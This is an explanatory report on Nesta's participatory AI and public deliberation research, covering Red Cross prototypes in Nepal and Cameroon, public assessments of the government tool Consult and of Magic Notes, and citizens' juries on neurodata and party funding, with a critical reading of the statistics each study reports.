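The 2020 report most clearly influenced the AI4CI Hub's research strategy, which responded to it. Bullock and colleagues quoted the report's advice on UK AI policy and its appeal for £10 million, and they cited a 2022 publication by Berditchevskaia and colleagues when arguing for combining AI with collective intelligence.

In their strategy, researchers first use AI to make sense of information from many people and devices, then build software agents that use the results to advise people and organisations. "Climate avatars", for example, would answer questions about weather and climate data in ordinary language. Much of this is closer to OneSoil than to CAT Lab, since people mainly provide data and receive advice. Patients with diabetes are to help design health tools, but Bullock and colleagues say less than Berditchevskaia and Baeck did about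 letting the public decide what AI is for.

The government's average of about £11 million per hub was close to the amount proposed in the 2020 report. This is probably a coincidence, since the other eight hubs had different subjects. Nesta is a partner in the Hub, so the strategy is not an independent endorsement of the report.

### Language models and the claims they have overtaken

*How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is about the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Berditchevskaia is one of its 28 authors. According to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, researchers at Copenhagen Business School and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development led the work. The author list doesn't show who contributed which ideas, so the argument shouldn't be credited mainly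 to her.

The authors argue that language models can help groups deliberate, make decisions and solve problems, but can also do harm. The Lamarr Institute's *How Large Language Models Affect Social Collaboration* says a central risk is that people will see less diverse information. The authors want developers to be more open about how they make the models, and want someone to monitor the effects.

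Basic statistics shows why diversity matters so much to a crowd. Suppose that *n* people estimate a quantity, their errors average out to zero, each person's errors have variance σ² (a measure of how large they typically are), and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the crowd's average is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 people make independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance of their average is 1% of one person's. If they all consult the same model and ρ rises to 0.3, the variance is about 31% of one person's, so the crowd is only as accurate as three or four independent people, and recruiting more members would hardly help. A good model could still improve the result if it made each person's estimate much more accurate, so the effect on a real group depends on how the model changes both individual accuracy and the correlation between errors.

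Advances in language models have also made several claims in the 2020 report out of date. Berditchevskaia and Baeck wrote that AI had little ability to transfer skills from one kind of problem to another, and listed learning from a few examples as a human strength. By 2026 a single model could translate, write software and interpret images, and could often take on a new task from a short instruction. They also found that real-time collaboration between people and AI took place mostly in laboratories and games, but it is now part of many people's working day. In the follow-up article, published less than three years before ChatGPT appeared, Nesta discussed generative AI as a prospect for the next five to ten years, with the design of cities and public buildings as its main example.

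The Early Warning Project's division of labour also looks less secure, now that the best AI systems forecast almost as well as the best people. Berditchevskaia and Baeck listed resistance to social bias among the strengths of machines, but this claim was doubtful from the start, since later in the same report they cited studies in which AI reinforced historical biases in criminal justice and welfare.

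The reports' concern for volunteers remains more relevant. The software at Cochrane Crowd and Snapshot Wisconsin took over the simplest cases and left the unusual ones to people. Newer models can also handle many of the unusual cases, so projects that want to keep their volunteers will need to offer them something other than the work software can't do.

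## AI prototypes with aid workers and research with the public

Berditchevskaia and Baeck argued in 2020 that the public should help decide what AI is for. From 2021 Berditchevskaia tried this in her projects, first with Red Cross staff and volunteers in Nepal and Cameroon, and later with members of the British public.

### How participatory AI works

Participatory AI grew out of participatory design, which researchers in Scandinavia began in the 1970s so that new computer systems would reflect the needs and values of the people who used them. Berditchevskaia, Eirini Malliaraki and Peach reviewed AI projects of this kind in Nesta's *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation*, a briefing paper from September 2021. They divided the making of an AI system into four stages: choosing the problem, collecting the data, developing the algorithm, and running and overseeing the result. People outside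 the technical team can take part in any of these stages, at one of four levels:

| Level | What participants do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give their views outside the development process, with no guarantee of affecting the AI | Somali refugees described how families prepare to flee |
| Contribution | Complete one task the developers need, such as labelling data | Emergency volunteers corrected AI labels on photographs of hurricane damage |
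| Collaboration | Take part at several points and discuss the model with the developers | Staff, volunteers and recipients of a food charity helped design the software that allocates donations |
| Co-creation | Help start and oversee the project, as well as working on it throughout | Doctors and nurses developed a sepsis warning system with engineers |

In 2019, the hurricane volunteers spent two weeks checking pictures from social media. Their corrections showed that the software performed poorly on photographs taken from far away or in poor light. This helped the developers improve the software, but the volunteers had no say in its purpose. Wikipedia's engineers involved volunteers much more through ORES, a process for building moderation software with the people who edit each language's version. When the Spanish-language volunteers found an error in their model, they withdrew it.

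Co-creation is slow. The sepsis system took two and a half years, and a land-use model that researchers built with a community organisation in Zimbabwe took five. Berditchevskaia and her co-authors found almost no projects in which the people directly affected by an AI system had helped create it. The co-creators were usually professionals who would use the tool. The authors advised teams to settle at the outset who defines success, whose participation they need and for what purpose, what participants will get in return, and how the project will end.

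Nesta describes Berditchevskaia as "one of the first to develop participatory AI methods". Her own paper is good evidence against reading that claim broadly, because the sepsis, food charity and Wikipedia projects all came before it. It is more reasonable to say that she was early in adapting these methods for aid organisations. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI includes an entry on her four levels, titled *Participatory AI Framework*. The listing shows some recognition of the method but isn't a test of it.

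### Predicting what households in Nepal need

Berditchevskaia, Peach and Isabel Stewart put the method into practice in Nesta's *Localising AI for crisis response*, published in July 2022. Nesta worked with the Red Cross societies of Nepal and Cameroon, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) and Newcastle University. The UK Humanitarian Innovation Hub paid for the project.

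The Nepal Red Cross chose to work on a long-standing complaint from households that the blankets, clothes, buckets and other goods it distributed after disasters did not always meet their needs. The team built NFRI-Predict, named after "non-food relief items", to estimate which goods a household would consider essential after a flood. A Red Cross worker enters details such as the household's location, size and health problems, and the tool shows how important each item is likely to be.

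Volunteers surveyed more than 3,000 households in two districts, Sindhupalchok in the hills and Mahottari on the southern plains. The survey covered 22 items. The team used the answers to train one model for shelter and clothing and another for hygiene goods. Both used logistic regression, which gives each fact about a household a weight and converts the total into a probability. The team chose it because it is easier to explain than more complicated methods.

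In workshops, Red Cross staff and volunteers, local officials and residents discussed which facts the models should use. The team removed ethnicity because of local preferences, and the predictions remained about as accurate. However, the report's picture of the prototype still has a box for ethnicity.

The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*), the share of items the model called essential that really were, with recall (*R*), the share of essential items it found:

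F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The hygiene model scored 0.91 and the shelter model 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. High scores were easier to achieve because many households had called most items essential. If 83% of the answers had been "essential", a program that always gave that answer would have a precision of 0.83, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.91.

Nesta acknowledged that the models often classified non-essential items as essential. It considered this the less harmful kind of error, since the Red Cross already treated every item as essential. That is fair, but a tool that recommends nearly everything does little to address the households' original complaint. The models were also worse at predicting the clothing preferences of two ethnic groups, even though ethnicity was not an input.

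Twenty-two Red Cross staff in Kathmandu evaluated the tool in eight small groups by imagining using it in different situations. Six groups rated it above the current process for matching communities' needs and for helping the most vulnerable. Five thought it would speed up distribution. These were expectations, since nobody compared actual deliveries with and without the tool. Red Cross staff in Mustang, a mountain district, also preferred it, but would use it only if the team retrained it on data from their own district.

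### Answering rumours in Cameroon

The second prototype, Report and Respond, was a French-language text-message service for Red Cross volunteers. Volunteers could send in rumours they heard about COVID-19, and the software would match each one to a known category and return advice on how to respond. Another algorithm grouped rumours that might form new categories.

The team trained the model on community feedback that the IFRC already held. Cameroon Red Cross staff checked the labels on 530 comments and found that 130 were wrong, which left 400 for training. Eleven volunteers then tried a simpler version of the task on their phones, but a spot check found mistakes in 40 of 50 labels, so the team couldn't use their work. Staff suspected boredom or technical problems. The volunteers had also received only a short briefing and may have misunderstood the task.

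Participation was more useful in testing. Five staff members wrote new rumours in more natural language, and the model's F1 score on these was 0.75, down from 0.86 on the original test data. Some of the new rumours belonged to more than one category, which the model handled badly. The original test had not exposed this weakness. The team recommended fixing it before anyone used the tool, but didn't fix it during the project.

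Seventeen volunteers, in six groups, compared the tool with their paper-based system. All six groups expected faster responses, and five expected to meet communities' needs better. In a separate questionnaire, all 24 volunteers, including some who did not fully understand how the tool worked, agreed that people should trust computers to help them understand community feedback. High trust may not be a good result, because the model was only 58% accurate on one category of rumour. The workshops in Cameroon involved only Red Cross staff and volunteers, so the people who would hear the tool's answers did not evaluate them.

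Nesta left deployment out of the project and said the rumour service needed more work before field testing. The Cameroon Red Cross had no permanent staff who could develop AI models, and it lacked the systems to maintain the data. There is no record of either society deploying its tool.

Nesta says Berditchevskaia also applied participatory AI with the Met Office, the UK's weather service, but gives no details. In a later project, Nesta asked people who had experienced an earthquake to judge ADA, a tool for assessing damage. They watched demonstrations, discussed the risks and answered polls, much as participants do in the Centre's research on public services in the UK.

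### Testing a government AI tool with the public

Nesta uses the term "AI social readiness" for whether an AI tool is acceptable to the public it will affect, as distinct from whether it works technically. To assess this, an independent expert first uses information from the tool's developer to check it against a standard list of risks. Nesta then makes short videos about the tool, and its own team, an AI expert and the developer check the scripts.

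Small groups spend about three and a half hours with a facilitator. They learn about AI and the public service in question, then discuss the tool's benefits, risks and possible safeguards. They answer questions throughout, so the researchers can follow changes in opinion. Nesta summarises the results in an "advisory label" for officials deciding whether to buy or use the tool.

Nesta published the first assessment, *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, in July 2025, with Berditchevskaia as first-listed author. It examined Consult, software that uses a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time) to find themes in the public's responses to government proposals. Officials decide which themes to use. The Incubator for AI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), developed Consult, so this assessment is probably the work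 for DSIT that Nesta lists in her profile.

Nesta held 18 sessions with 144 adults in May and June 2025, half of them online and the rest in London, Manchester and Newcastle. Participants received £70 or £90. After learning about and discussing the tool, they gave these answers:

| Question or statement | Positive or agree | Neutral | Negative or disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do you feel about public services using this tool? | 60% | 22% | 18% |
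| I value its benefits | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| I am comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 24% | 34% |
| The benefits outweigh the risks | 45% | 26% | 28% |
| It will benefit this public service | 67% | 22% | 10% |

Most participants liked the tool, but only 45% thought that its benefits outweighed its risks. Even in a random sample of this size, the margin of error on that figure would be about plus or minus eight percentage points. A quarter of participants came from North East England, which has about 4% of the UK population, and only 3% came from the South East, though Nesta describes the group as broadly reflective of the UK. The study is therefore better evidence of people's reasons than of the exact level of national support.

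Participants felt reassured because Consult had a narrow task and left decisions to officials. They doubted that it would understand slang, sarcasm or strong emotion, and some disliked relying on an American company. More than three-quarters remained concerned that someone could manipulate the model, even after hearing how the developers planned to prevent it. When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85% included human oversight.

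The share of participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45% during the sessions. Nesta calls this an 11% increase, but it is 11 percentage points, or about a third more people. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the information, the discussion or simply being consulted.

The Incubator accepted the recommendations. It said it was already testing other models and working with academics to look for ways the tool could be manipulated. It also reported that analysing one recent consultation had cost less than £240 in model fees. This only partly answered the participants, who had also asked about development and maintenance costs.

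Nesta next assessed Magic Notes, which transcribes and summarises conversations for social workers. Nesta reported that this time 74% of participants thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Only 13% were satisfied with the current social care process, compared with 27% for government consultations, so people may have accepted more risk because they thought the existing service was worse. Participants wanted such assessments to happen before a tool was widely used.

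### Brain data and party funding

The Consult study was a deliberative poll, in which people answer questions before and after learning about and discussing a subject. A citizens' jury is usually smaller and depends more on discussion. Its members hear from specialists over several meetings and often make recommendations at the end. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones describe juries as aids to policymaking that researchers also increasingly use.

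Berditchevskaia was named first on the team behind Nesta's *A citizens’ jury exploring public views on neurotechnology and neurodata*. Neurotechnology records signals from the brain and nervous system or sends signals to them, and neurodata is the information it collects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned the jury to inform its guidance for companies, and DSIT's Regulatory Innovation Office funded the jury. Twenty jurors met online three times in March 2026.

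Most jurors knew little about the technology but soon became enthusiastic about its medical uses. They also accepted devices that help people sleep, and many were comfortable with monitoring tiredness to prevent accidents at work. But many opposed using brain data to measure employees' concentration or students' productivity. They feared discrimination against older and neurodivergent people, and doubted that anyone could freely refuse an employer or a school. The same headset might detect both a tired driver and a distracted clerk, so rules that follow the jurors' distinction would need to cover how organisations use the data as well as the devices themselves.

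Most jurors opposed a complete ban. They wanted restrictions on collecting brain data from children, and on using it for advertising or to decide who can get insurance. Several wanted stricter standards for devices that send signals to the brain as well as read signals from it. Many supported a new legal category for brain data, because people cannot fully control what it reveals.

In *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin considered the report valuable for privacy professionals despite the small number of jurors. Nesta mostly describes opinions with words such as "many" and "some" instead of exact counts. That suits a group of 20, but makes it hard to tell how close some of the disagreements were.

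Berditchevskaia also worked on a deliberative poll for the Electoral Commission. Nesta reported the poll in *A roadmap for rebuilding public trust in politics*. New Citizen Project, a consultancy, led the design of the sessions, and the Centre ran them and analysed the results. Seventy-two people discussed party funding in nine online workshops in February 2026 and divided points among six possible reforms. Limits on donations and more public funding each received 22% of the points, closing loopholes 21% and larger fines 19%. Lower limits on election spending and lower thresholds for reporting donations got the rest.

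Support for public funding started at 13% and grew as participants learned about systems in other countries, which shows how much the choice of information can matter in a deliberative poll. Nesta reports that 93% agreed that reform could rebuild trust. Its web summary links that figure to a package of four reforms, but according to the full report, participants were judging their own three favourite reforms.

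### Who makes the final decision

Participation can leave the real decisions with the developer or the organisation that commissioned the research. In *Power to the People?*, Elish, Gabriel, Mohamed and colleagues (2022) complained that it was unclear what meaningful participation in AI involves or what it should achieve. CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* warns that without meaningful participation, AI in aid work can exploit the people it is supposed to help. Its 2024 pilot with refugees in Kenya found serious gaps between theory and practice.

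Berditchevskaia and her co-authors had made much the same criticism in 2021, writing that organisations often use the label of participation to justify plans that are not open to change, and that participation could become "deliberately performative" if developers set its limits too narrowly. In the Red Cross project, Nesta found it hard to move away from the usual arrangement in which local organisations carry out other people's plans. Even so, the Red Cross teams helped choose the problems, and the discussions in Nepal changed the model.

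Participants in the UK studies had less power. By the 2021 definitions, the Consult study counts as consultation, the lowest of the four levels, because it took place outside the development process and couldn't guarantee any change. Nesta says its assessment gives the public "a decisive voice", which is hard to reconcile with an advisory label. Some participants asked why the government should automate consultations instead of looking for better ways to hear from people. Nesta passed this on as advice to consider wider reforms, but the assessment had taken the tool as its starting point.

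The ICO's jurors also wanted to discuss what kind of future with neurotechnology would be desirable. Nesta said there wasn't time and that much of this was outside the regulator's remit. Nesta recommended a wider public conversation.

Nesta has criticised AI companies for making only vague commitments to use the public input they collect. Public bodies could avoid the same criticism by stating before an assessment begins which results would lead them to delay or abandon a tool. Participants would then know what their answers could change, although they still couldn't withdraw a tool themselves, as the Spanish-language Wikipedia volunteers could with their model.
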